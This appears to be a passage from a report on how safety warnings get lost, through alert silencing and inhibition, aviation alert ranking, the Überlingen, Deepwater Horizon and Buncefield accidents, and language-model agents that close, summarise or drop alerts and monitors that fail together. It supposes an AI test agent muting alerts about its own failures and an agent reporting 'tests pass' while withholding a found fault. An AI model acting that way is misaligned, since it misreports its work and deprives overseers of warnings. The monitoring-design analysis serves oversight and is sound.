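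Grafana warns that careless inhibition rules can silently suppress alerts, and recommends silences or scheduled mute periods for most purposes. A silence can also hide an intrusion, but it ends on a known date. An inhibition rule can sit unused for a year and then take effect during an emergency, when engineers have little time to check for missing alerts.

### How aircraft rank and withhold alerts

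Before an aircraft flies, its designers have to decide how to rank its warnings and when to switch them off. FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) gives manufacturers guidance on how to do this, but they may show by other means that they meet the underlying regulations.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) sorts every alert into one of three levels by what the crew must do. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution requires immediate awareness but a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and perhaps a later response. Among warnings, those that require a response within seconds come first. A serious problem that can wait an hour therefore ranks below a smaller one that requires an immediate response.

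An alert's level can also change with the phase of flight. The shop could likewise vary the severity of the password warning instead of fixing it, because the warning is much more urgent at 16:30 than it would be the day before a release.

Only one alert sound should play at a time. The current sound normally finishes first, but a more urgent alert has to interrupt it if waiting would leave the crew too little time to respond. The interrupted alert may restart afterwards if its cause persists. If both alerts need immediate attention, the manufacturer has to provide another effective way to present the interrupted one.

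The FAA allows manufacturers to inhibit an alert if it could dangerously distract the crew, if it adds nothing useful, or if a single higher-level alert can replace it and others with the same cause. For example, an aircraft close to take-off speed may have too little runway left to stop, so a chime about a minor fault could distract the crew and provoke a response more dangerous than the fault. The manufacturer should evaluate such inhibits for take-off and landing, and document tests and analyses showing that holding alerts back does not harm safety. Few companies that mute alerts on their own servers are likely to do this kind of testing and documentation.

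Pilots can inhibit some alerts, for instance when they plan to land with an unusual flap setting that would trigger a configuration alert. While an alert is inhibited, the cockpit should clearly show that the crew has turned it off. Pilots can also clear a message from the display, but they should be able to recall it if the problem remains. The FAA rules out pulling a circuit breaker as the main way to silence a false alert. The equivalent for an AI company would be stopping a whole monitor to silence one noisy alert, which would also remove all the monitor's other warnings.

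The FAA's *AC 25-23* (2000) recommends a priority order for 21 spoken alerts. A warning that the aircraft has flown into windshear, a sudden change in wind, comes first, followed by warnings to pull up because of the ground. Instructions from TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens, rank twentieth, below even a reminder that the flaps are not set for landing.

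The list decides which voice alert plays when several are due, and many of the alerts ranked above TCAS are short, so its position does not mean that a collision matters less than the flaps. For the pilot's response, FAA's *Air Carrier Operational Approval and Use of TCAS II* (2011) gives stall, windshear and ground warnings precedence over TCAS, particularly within 2,500 feet of the ground. A pilot who climbs to avoid traffic while the aircraft is stalling may lose control of it, and one who descends near a mountain may hit it.

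The European rule, EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.070 Failure mode* (2013), contains a similar order but lets TCAS alerts sound at the same time as spoken terrain alerts. This avoids the delay that the American rules impose on the traffic alert, but one voice may mask the other.

Pilots can get into the habit of switching off warnings even when the switch is guarded. The FAA's guidance on terrain warnings suggests a guarded switch, so that pilots don't turn the warnings off by reflex, and requires the cockpit to show which functions are off. The switch has a legitimate use, because the system gives unwanted alerts at airports missing from its database. But AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that the FAA has since warned operators about pilots who inhibit the alerts because they are a nuisance in low flight. If the alerts are still off when the weather worsens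 and the pilots lose track of where they are, the aircraft can hit the ground without a warning.

### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The two aircraft were at the same altitude on a clear night, and both had TCAS. *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* describes how both were in contact with the same controller, who was working alone.

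The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their TCAS told them to climb, and one of the crew pointed this out, but they continued down. The Boeing's TCAS had meanwhile told its pilots to descend, and they did.

The controller and TCAS both recognised that the aircraft were too close, but their remedies were incompatible. The two TCAS units had coordinated so that the Tupolev would climb while the other aircraft descended, but the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. If he had said nothing, the crew would probably have climbed. By the definition used here, his instruction interfered with the TCAS warning, although he gave it to prevent the same collision.

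The crew also lacked a clear rule for choosing between the two. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that BFU, the German agency that investigated the accident, found the international rules on responding to such systems ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. BFU also criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, for its controller training and safety management. A clear rule might have saved both aircraft, but it would not have changed the conditions that led one controller to notice the conflict late.

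Under FAA guidance by 2011, pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction, and a controller's instruction alone is not a reason to do so. Pilots may decline to follow TCAS if following it would endanger the flight, or if the crew can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but they still may not do the opposite. TCAS has priority partly because a controller may not know that it has issued an instruction, while the other aircraft's TCAS may already be relying on that instruction. Pilots report a TCAS manoeuvre as soon as they can, and controllers then avoid contradicting it.

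AI monitors can produce the same conflict if they give orders as well as warnings. Suppose the shop's scanner tells the library agent to stop immediately because of a leaked password, while the model monitor tells it to finish because stopping halfway would corrupt the customer database. The company has to decide beforehand which instruction the agent follows, because ranking the two messages in a queue would not resolve the conflict. If the agent doesn't stop, any other component acting on the scanner's instruction needs to be notified.

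### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven of the crew. That July, the rig's chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, told a federal panel that the general alarm had been in "inhibited" mode. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010) reports his explanation that in this mode the control panel would show a problem, but no alarm would sound across the rig. He said he had discovered this about a year earlier, and that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

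Williams also testified that the alarm did not go off during the emergency and that workers had to use the loudspeakers, according to Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on Gulf rig disabled before oil*. Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed his account. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* says the company provided statements from crew members who had heard alarms. Transocean also released part of an inspection report from that April, which found no gas detectors inhibited except those being serviced.

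The inspection does not settle the matter, because the detectors are separate from the general alarm. Every detector could have been working and reporting to the panel while the panel kept the siren off. Any alarms the crew heard may have been local or set off by hand. Williams's account is specific, and it is more credible if he did complain before the accident. But it is still testimony, and it does not show how many people an automatic siren would have saved.

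If his account is right, the managers chose a bad remedy for a real problem. Tired crews need sleep, and people learn to ignore a siren after repeated false alarms. But the inhibit covered the whole rig for about a year, so the alarm depended on someone at the panel noticing the problem and deciding to wake everybody.

A delay would have reduced the false alarms at less risk. For example, the siren could have sounded one minute after a detector tripped, unless the person on watch had checked and cancelled it. If that person was busy or absent, the siren would still have woken the crew. A minute may be too long where gas can ignite, so the delay would have to be short enough for the hazard. The same principle works for a review queue. If nobody responds to a held warning by a deadline, it should go to another person instead of expiring.

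### Language models that close alerts

A language model that sorts alerts can merge them, rank them, or close them without showing them to anyone. Closing is the riskiest, and the most useful measure is the share of real incidents the model closes. Anthropic's test of Claude Code's automatic mode allows an estimate of this share, because the slower check in effect closes an alert whenever it clears an action the fast filter flagged.

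The slower check cleared about 95 per cent of the filter's false alarms, but it also cleared about 11 per cent of the excessive actions that the filter had caught. The second figure comes from only five or six cases, all of them actions by coding agents. A model that closes network or cloud alerts could do better or worse.

Suppose nonetheless that a company gets 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real, and its model closes alerts at those rates. About 56 alerts remain, of which 9 are real. If staff can read 50 of them, they will see about 8 real ones. If they instead picked 50 at random from the original 1,000, they would see one real alert every two days on average. This is the best argument for automatic closing. An overloaded team already leaves most alerts unread, so without the model's judgement, which alerts get read is left to chance. People also misjudge the alerts they do read,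 as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026 when they let the evaluation continue.

However, ranking would produce the same gain. If the model moved the other 944 alerts to the bottom of the queue instead of closing them, staff would read the same 50 and see the same 8 real warnings. An engineer who later investigated a related problem could still find the others open in the queue. Supporters of closing can reply that alerts in a pile growing by hundreds a day are effectively closed, and that an explicit closure with a reason is easier to audit. Both points hold if the closed alerts remain searchable and a related alert can reopen them.

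The success rate of such a model can be misleading because nearly all the alerts were false to begin with. In this example, 99.9 per cent of its closures are correct, yet it closes one real incident in nine. A model that closed every alert would be right 99 per cent of the time.

Checking closed alerts at random reveals little about this, because only about one in 850 is real. A reviewer who read five a day would expect to take 170 working days to find one. If reading an alert costs $10, finding a real one costs about $8,500. That is too much to spend on discovering a failed test but very little for discovering that a customer database was stolen, which is a reason to set different rules for different kinds of alert.

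Serious incidents often raise several alerts, but the extra alerts may add little protection, because a model that misunderstands the first is likely to misunderstand the rest for the same reason. If the model wrongly closes one alert in nine, the chance that it closes all three alerts about an incident would be about one in 700 if its mistakes were independent, but could be as high as one in nine if they aren't.

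If the model wrongly closes a whole type of alert, the mistake can also perpetuate itself, because staff stop learning about that type and the record of closures looks like evidence that it never mattered. A company can limit this by letting the model close only types of alert that people have reviewed recently and in reasonable numbers, while still letting it merge and rank the others.

### What a suppression rule should state

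Every suppression rule, whether a person or a model writes it, should state its reason, scope and expiry, and have a record and an owner. For example, the shop's engineer might want to mute failed tests while the library agent moves the database to a new server.

| Condition | Example for the shop | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The move makes tests that use the old server fail | Nobody can tell when the rule is no longer needed |
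| Scope | Connection failures from the test agent on the old server | The rule hides a password warning or a failure elsewhere |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | The rule outlasts the move |
| Record | A list of every muted alert, and a notice at the top of the queue | The engineer mistakes silence for health |
| Owner | The engineer on duty, by name | Everyone assumes that somebody else is watching |

The reason given for muting alerts should explain why they need no action. "Too noisy" describes a problem for the reader but doesn't show that the alerts are wrong. According to Williams, alarms on Deepwater Horizon were inhibited so the crew could sleep, which had no bearing on whether an alarm was real.

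Expiry matters most when a company creates many silences. Suppose staff add five a week, each of which hides a random 1 per cent of alert types. After a year, the silences will hide about 93 per cent of all types if nobody removes any, but only about 5 per cent if each expires after a week. In process plants, operators "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a limited period. Staff can defeat expiry by renewing silences out of habit, so each renewal should require a new reason. After two or three renewals, the problem is probably the monitor, and someone should repair it.

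The record has to keep the muted alerts themselves, because a count of 300 would not show that one of them concerned a password. When the silence ends, the owner should check the list for alerts that don't fit the reason for the silence. If the list is long, a program can group similar alerts first, so that 299 connection failures take up one line and the password alert is easy to see.

The owner should not be the component that the alerts are about. A test agent with access to the silencing page might mute alerts about its own failures because they clutter its work, without intending to deceive. It could reasonably request a silence, but a person or another program should approve it. That approval needs to be quick, or staff will remove the check by giving the agent advance permission to create silences.

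## Warnings lost between language-model agents

Language-model agents usually rewrite the messages they pass on, so a warning can be lost between two agents even when the channel is clear and no silence or inhibition rule blocks it. Those mechanisms stop a warning without changing its wording.

An agent can take account of another agent's work only if a program puts text about that work into the first agent's input. Four methods are common. A direct message goes from one agent's output to another's input. A coordinating agent collects the others' results and decides what to tell each of them. A summary replaces a long record with a short one, which saves money and gives the next agent less to read. Shared memory is a file or database that agents write to and can consult later. Most systems combine several of these methods, and agents sometimes improvise their own channels, as OpenAI's agents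 did with their message board.

### Four ways to lose a warning

Suppose the online shop adds a coordinating agent, which assigns work to the three coding agents and writes a summary for the engineer before each release. While updating the payment library, the library agent finds the new version charges customers twice if their connection drops at the wrong moment.

| Loss | What happens in the shop | What the records show |
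|---|---|---|
| The agent never reports the problem | The library agent tells the coordinating agent, "Update finished, tests pass" | The agent's working notes mention the double charge, but its message does not |
| A summary drops the warning | The coordinating agent writes, "Payment library updated" | The message contains the warning, but the summary does not |
| The receiver ignores it | The feature agent reads the warning and builds the new checkout on the faulty version | The warning is in the agent's input, but its code takes no account of it |
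| The group talks the dissenter out of it | The other agents reply that all the tests pass, and the library agent withdraws its warning | The warning is in the early messages but not in the final decision |

Some of these losses are not interference as defined here. If the library agent would have kept quiet even when working alone, it failed to warn anyone, but that is not interference. The loss would be interference if the coordinating agent had told it to answer only "done" or "failed", because that instruction kept the warning out.

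A withdrawn warning is harder to classify, because it is not interference when evidence about the problem persuades an agent to change its mind. If the test agent shows that the library's makers fixed the fault this morning, the library agent should withdraw its warning. If the test agent only repeats that the tests pass, and no test covers a dropped connection, it has added no relevant evidence. An engineer could rerun the discussion with the other agents' answers but without their reasons. If the library agent still withdraws the warning, the reasons were not needed to change its mind. Agreement alone is some evidence when the agents have judged independently, but much weaker evidence when they are copies of one model and share its errors.

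### What failure counts can and cannot show

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Six expert annotators developed a list of 14 types of failure from 150 traces. The types fall into three categories, covering system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. The annotators' agreement scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then applied the list to the larger collection.

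Withheld information accounted for 0.85 per cent of the failures, and ignored input from another agent accounted for 1.90 per cent. The shares for the 14 failure types add up to about 100 per cent, so they appear to be shares of all labelled failures, not of runs. Together, these two types would make up about 27 in every thousand failures.

That small number probably understates the problem for warnings. An annotator can identify withheld information only if the trace shows that the agent had it. The traces also come from agents doing ordinary tasks, and most of those runs may not have contained a warning. A company needs to know what fraction of real warnings disappear, and calculating that requires a count of the warnings that got through as well as a breakdown of failures.

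Developers of open-source multi-agent systems report more problems with running and coordinating agents than with communication. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, gathered 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and manual checks reduced these to 944. Problems in running and coordinating agents made up 22.0 per cent, problems with memory and stored state 14.7 per cent, and communication problems 2.6 per cent.

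Many losses of information are counted in the two larger categories, so the small size of the communication category does not mean that information usually gets through. Rehman and colleagues counted 62 failures of coordination or hand-off, and 42 cases in which a system failed to keep or retrieve context in its memory. One developer reported that a team's shared context vanished whenever work moved to the next agent. Another found that the system did not correctly combine updates from agents running in parallel, and some agents' contributions were missing from the final record. If one of those contributions had been a warning, the software would have lost it even though the agent had reported it properly.

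Issue trackers record only what users notice. Crashes are obvious, but a missing warning looks the same as having nothing to report, so this method probably undercounts lost warnings too.

### Facts that only one agent has

Psychologists study how groups pool information using hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that everyone has favour a wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that individual members hold. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the classic study in 1985. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that human groups in these experiments spent much more of their discussion on facts they all had, and solved the tasks less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

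Language models also have difficulty combining information that is split among them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks, with ten sessions per task. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a city across a bridge has hotels with supplies, that a town reached through a tunnel offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up a hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts favour the hill, which also has a driveway.

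When the facts were divided among their members, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. The best group, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent, while a single copy with all the facts reached 98.1 per cent. Newer models may do better, but within this set, models that were better individually did not reliably form better groups. Some versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

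The agents failed mostly because they did not share the facts they held. When Li and colleagues attached everything each agent knew to its first message on 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain could be smaller on other tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0 per cent on the full set, well above its starting figure here. But the agents succeeded almost every time once the facts were shared, which is strong evidence that they could do the reasoning.

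Groups gained less from discussion as they grew. Groups of three agents improved by 34.8 percentage points after talking, and groups of seven by 0.6. This evidence is weaker because each group size had different tasks, and each size above four had only five.

An agent in these experiments didn't know that its fact was unusual or important, whereas the library agent that discovers a double charge can presumably see that it is a problem. The experiments are more like a case where the library agent knows that the new version retries a payment after a dropped connection, and the feature agent knows that the shop's code does too. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they mean a customer may pay twice. No agent would send a warning unless one of them mentioned what it knew.

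### When a correct agent is outnumbered

A warning can fail even after an agent states it, because the group may decide against it. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They used models that anyone can download, with about 3 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round.

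The researchers compared the agents' first answers with the group's final answer on six sets of questions. In 13.50 per cent of debates, a minority of agents started out right but failed to change the outcome. In another 5.78 per cent, the minority succeeded. The group therefore ended up right in about three in ten of the debates where only a minority started out right. For ethics questions, the proportion was about one in sixteen.

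These figures do not show how often agents changed their minds under pressure, because an agent that is outvoted without giving in counts the same as one that gives in. Social influence is still probably part of the explanation, since many failures first appeared in the second round, when agents had just read one another's answers, and agents grew more confident even when they were wrong. Raising the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but it increased the number of correct minorities that lost.

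*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecast in which criticism from other agents eliminated a correct minority view. In another forecast, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Finding almost nothing is itself a warning, but it is easily lost because an agent summarizing findings has little reason to mention it.

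### How repeated claims spread

An agent often receives the same claim from several others. For example, three agents may reassure it that the tests pass while only one warns of a double charge. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such repetition by planting a false claim and tracking which agents relied on it.

Their model gives each agent that accepts the claim a chance β of persuading each agent that reads its output in the next round. If k of an agent's sources accept the claim and act independently, the chance that at least one persuades it is

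1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

For agents that all read one another's messages, the researchers estimated β, the chance that an agent accepts a claim from one source in a round, at 37 per cent. The chance rises to 75 per cent if three sources repeat the claim. Agents that had accepted the claim abandoned it at a rate of only 2.5 per cent a round. The model treats the sources as independent, which is doubtful when agents copied the claim from one another, though its curves fitted the recorded spread closely.

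In the main experiment, the researchers put the claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions. It eventually spread to every agent in five of six frameworks, even in some systems with an agent assigned to review the work. Instructions carry more authority than messages from other agents, so the experiment probably overstates how readily agents would accept a warning from another agent. When the researchers later inserted bare false claims into ordinary messages, few affected the final result.

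How far a claim spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks where every worker reports to a coordinating agent, a claim that started with the coordinator reached all the agents. A claim that started with a worker affected 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. If true warnings spread in the same way, a warning from the shop's library agent would go no further than the coordinating agent unless that agent accepted it, so the arrangement that helps contain mistakes would also hinder warnings.

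Xie and colleagues also built a program that sits between the agents and splits each message into separate claims. It passes on claims that follow from those it has already confirmed, sends back claims that contradict them, and checks the rest or marks them as uncertain. In tests on three frameworks, 89 to 94 per cent of runs ended without the planted claim in the final result, depending on how much the program checked. The fastest setting used about 21,000 tokens and 150 seconds for each usable, uncontaminated result, and the strictest used about 58,000 tokens and 218 seconds. Asking agents to review their own messages took about 13,000 tokens and 92 seconds, but only 32 per cent of those runs ended without the planted claim.

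A defence of this kind could block true warnings. If the program has already confirmed that the payment library works, it will treat the double-charge warning as a contradiction and return it to the library agent to rewrite. After a set number of attempts, it will leave the warning out. A company that used such a program would have to exempt warnings from blocking and deliver them with the conflicting evidence attached.

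### The arithmetic of relaying

Suppose a warning needs five hand-offs to reach the engineer, and each hand-off keeps it with probability 0.9. The probability that all five keep it is

0.9⁵ = 0.59.

If each hand-off keeps a warning with probability p, the warning survives n hand-offs with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.9, the chance of delivery falls below one half at the seventh hand-off. For nine in ten warnings to survive five hand-offs, each hand-off would have to keep about 98 per cent of the warnings it receives.

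Multiplying the probabilities assumes that a hand-off's chance of keeping the warning doesn't depend on what the warning says or what happened to it earlier. Real warnings differ, so a chain can be more reliable than the formula predicts. Suppose half of them are so clear that no agent drops them, and the other half have a 0.8 chance of surviving each hand-off. The first hand-off still keeps 90 per cent, but five hand-offs keep 66 per cent instead of the formula's 59, because most of the warnings that survive the early steps are clear ones. Agents that exchange several messages also get more than one chance to pass a warning on.

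A chain can also do worse, because each rewrite may make the warning easier to drop. "Some customers will pay twice" might become "possible payment problem" and then "minor notes on payments". If the probabilities of keeping the warning at the five hand-offs are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, only 32 per cent of warnings arrive. Even a warning that arrives may be useless if it no longer names the faulty library.

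There are few measurements to put into the formula. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 for agents that work in sequence, which would give 66 per cent over five steps without repeats. Their estimate is for a false claim planted in instructions, and β could be much lower for a warning in an ordinary message.

Adding a second route helps more than slightly improving the first. If a warning also goes directly to the engineer, and that message has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, the chance that at least one copy arrives rises from 59 to 96 per cent. This again assumes that the two routes fail independently. The second copy doesn't help if the engineer is too busy to read either message.

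### Warnings that summaries have to copy

One remedy is to take the warning out of the text that agents rewrite. The library agent would fill in a separate record with fixed fields:

```
id: W-17
problem: payment library 4.0 can charge customers twice
evidence: test log, entry 2214
act_before: 17:00
status: open
may_close: engineer on duty
```

An ordinary program then copies every open record into the next agent's input and attaches it to every summary. The coordinating agent can write anything in its summary but cannot remove the record. Only the engineer named in the record's last field can close it.

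None of the experiments above tested a protected field. The nearest evidence comes from comparing agents that were asked to share information with agents whose information was shared for them. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information, the groups got 46.7 per cent of answers right, compared with 92.6 per cent when their information was attached automatically. The first test used only three of the 18 tasks in the second, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it supports having a program do the copying.

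Li and colleagues also tried adding a separate agent that summarised everything the others had disclosed in each round. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to only 24.1 per cent, although Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 17.3 to 71.3. A summary or a warning field can include only what the agents report. The company could therefore require every report to contain either a warning or the word "none", so that an agent has to consider each time whether a warning is needed. An agent might still write "none" out of habit, so an engineer would have to compare some of those reports with the agents' working notes.

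Structured messages can also cause losses. Rehman and colleagues describe a case in which a coordinating agent sent structured data to a program that expected plain text. If the shop's software rejected a badly formed warning, the warning would be lost because of the field meant to protect it. The software should instead deliver the original text with a note of the error.

Open warnings also accumulate. If the shop's agents add eight a day and the engineer closes six, every agent will have 40 more to read after 20 working days. The program can limit this by merging true duplicates and sending each agent only the records that affect its work, while the engineer still sees the full list.

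### Making the group answer an objection

An agent may still ignore a warning that has been copied to it. The company could stop the group from finalising a decision until some agent has replied to each open warning with evidence. A reply of "all tests pass" would also have to identify a test that drops the connection during a payment. A program can check that the test exists and ran, but deciding whether it answers the warning takes judgement, and a model may get that wrong.

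Li and colleagues tested a related procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent for GPT-4.1, from 17.3 to 72.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3 to 74.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The test changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from raising objections and how much from sharing facts.

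Ordering an agent to disagree is a poor substitute for answering real objections. On three tasks, one assigned dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. An agent told to object regardless of the facts can lead a group to abandon a correct answer, and it would also give the engineer another source of false warnings.

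Longer discussion isn't a dependable remedy either. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20, although on three tasks the difference may be due to chance. Pitre and colleagues found that once agents agreed on a wrong interpretation, further rounds often preserved it. Access to evidence helped much more. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting agents retrieve documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. This is a good reason for a warning to link to its evidence, so that other agents can check it.

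### Judging in private first

Many failures begin when agents first read one another's answers, so each agent could record its judgement before the discussion. The shop's software would store the library agent's original warning. The agent could still change its mind for good reasons, but if it withdrew the warning, the engineer would see both the warning and the reason for the withdrawal.

A vote on these private judgements would often give the wrong answer. In the hidden-profile experiments, agents that answered before any discussion were right only 8 to 22 per cent of the time, because each lacked the others' facts. In the private step, each agent should therefore report its facts and warnings as well as its answer, and the agents should exchange these before deciding.

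Voting also works badly when only one agent is in a position to give the warning. If only the library agent has tested a dropped connection, the other agents' votes are weak evidence about the double charge. The company could instead let a single unanswered warning hold the release until the engineer has looked at it. But if five agents each raised a false objection on 2 per cent of releases, independently of one another, about one release in ten would be held needlessly. With 20 agents, it would be about one in three.

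### A direct line for every agent

The most reliable way to avoid losing warnings between agents is to let each agent contact a person directly, but that person may soon have too much to read. Suppose a company has 20 agents, each of which completes 100 tasks a day and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of them. They would produce 40 false alarms a day, which would fill most of a 50-place review queue. A hundred such agents would produce 200.

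Experiments with automatic warnings support the objection. Pitre and colleagues tried to predict when agents in a debate were about to settle on an answer too early, using 304 debates in which this happened about 134 times. A simple rule based on disagreement between agents caught 97 per cent of these cases, but only 45 per cent of its warnings were correct. It must therefore have fired in about 289 of the 304 debates, so its warnings gave an engineer almost no information. A statistical model trained on how the agents' answers and confidence changed gave about 154 warnings, roughly half as many, and 60 per cent of them were correct. But it caught only 69 per cent of the cases, missing about 38 more than the simple rule did.

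The company can keep the direct line but limit what goes through it. It could reserve the line for harm that nobody can undo after the next deadline, such as charging customers' cards, and send everything else to the ordinary queue. It could also give each agent a daily limit, so that one faulty agent cannot fill the line. Alarms over the limit should still go to the queue, because they may be real.

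Alternatively, the coordinating agent could have ten minutes to resolve an alarm before it goes to the engineer. If it resolved three-quarters of the 40 false alarms, the engineer would receive ten of them. But it could also dismiss a real warning, and the agent that raised the warning might accept the dismissal too easily. A program should therefore forward any alarm about irreversible harm, even one the sender has withdrawn, unless the coordinating agent's reply contains evidence the program can check.

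The value of a direct line to the engineer depends on how many of its alarms are false and what else the engineer could be reading. If an alarm costs $10 to read and a missed double charge costs $20,000, the line pays for itself when at least one alarm in 2,000 is real. This calculation assumes that the engineer has time to spare. Once the engineer's day is full, reading a false alarm means leaving another warning unread, so the company has to compare the direct line with the best other use of that time.

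## Monitors that fail together

In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several components at once. Suppose the online shop's scanner and model monitor read the shop's files with the same access key. The key expires on Sunday night, and on Monday neither can open the files. Neither has interfered with the other, because removing one would not let the other read the files. The engineer sees an empty queue, just as on a day without problems.

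Companies install a second monitor in case the first fails. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, point out that a shared cause can defeat this kind of redundancy. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, looks for groups of components with the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because these are the most likely to fail together. Two monitors that share a model, a log and an administrator would form such a group.

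Interference and common-cause failure are hard to tell apart when one monitor's output is another's input. To save money, the shop might let the model monitor read only the files that the scanner has marked as suspicious. If the scanner misses a password that is split across two lines, the model monitor never sees the file, and neither raises a warning. This is interference, because without the scanner's filter the model monitor would have read the file and could have raised the warning. Claude Code's two-step check of agents' actions has the same structure. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Separate keys would have prevented the Monday failure, whereas to address the filter problem, the model monitor should read some unmarked files as well.

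### The gauge and the switch at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), a report by the British regulators of major-hazard sites, describes the accident. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck, and the control room's display showed a constant level while the petrol kept rising. The tank overflowed at 05:37. A cloud of vapour spread beyond the site and exploded just after 06:01, by which time more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

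The depot had several safeguards against an overflow. Some depended on the gauge, and the others were out of order or came too late.

| Safeguard | Was it independent of the gauge? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Three alarms at different levels | No, all three used the gauge's reading | The reading stayed below all three limits |
| Supervisors watching the display | No, the display showed the gauge's reading | They relied on the alarms, and other windows covered the one for Tank 912 |
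| Emergency stop button on the screen | Yes, but someone had to know that the tank was too full | Nobody had ever connected it |
| High-level switch | Yes, it had its own sensor | It was disabled |
| Drivers and passers-by | Yes | They noticed the vapour after the tank had overflowed |

The high-level switch should have sounded an alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines when the tank's floating lid reached it. Staff tested it by raising a lever. The lever also had a lower position for tanks where the switch detects low levels, but on Tank 912 that position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to keep the lever horizontal between tests. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain the padlock's purpose to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff seem to have thought it was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, a test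 could show that the alarm worked and leave the switch disabled afterwards.

Neither the stuck gauge nor the switch's missing padlock could cause the other fault, but Motherwell looked after both systems, and the depot had no effective way of recording faults in either. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and the operations manager did not know how often it was happening. The regulators add that the failings of each system increased the depot's reliance on the other.

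Shared maintenance is a better explanation than chance for why the two faults coincided, even though their mechanisms appear unrelated. It allowed both faults to persist, and faults that last for months are much more likely to overlap than faults repaired the same day. With the switch disabled, the tank could overflow the next time the gauge stuck and nobody noticed.

*Buncefield* (Macleod, 2025) describes how supervisors at the Buncefield fuel depot set an alarm clock to ring when a tank should be nearly full, because they trusted neither the gauges nor the switches. The clock was independent of both, but it worked only for the one pipeline whose flow the supervisors controlled. Tank 912 was filling from another pipeline, and the supervisors did not know that its flow had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

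Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when a tank's level did not match the data on how fast it was filling. This kind of check works even when nobody knows which measurement is wrong. The shop could use it too, for example by raising an alarm when an agent's log shows no activity but its bill for model use keeps growing.

A flaw in a shared design can also disable safeguards at many sites at once. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* told other operators to check their own TAV switches. Similarly, a flaw in an AI monitor will affect every company that buys it.

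### The beta-factor model

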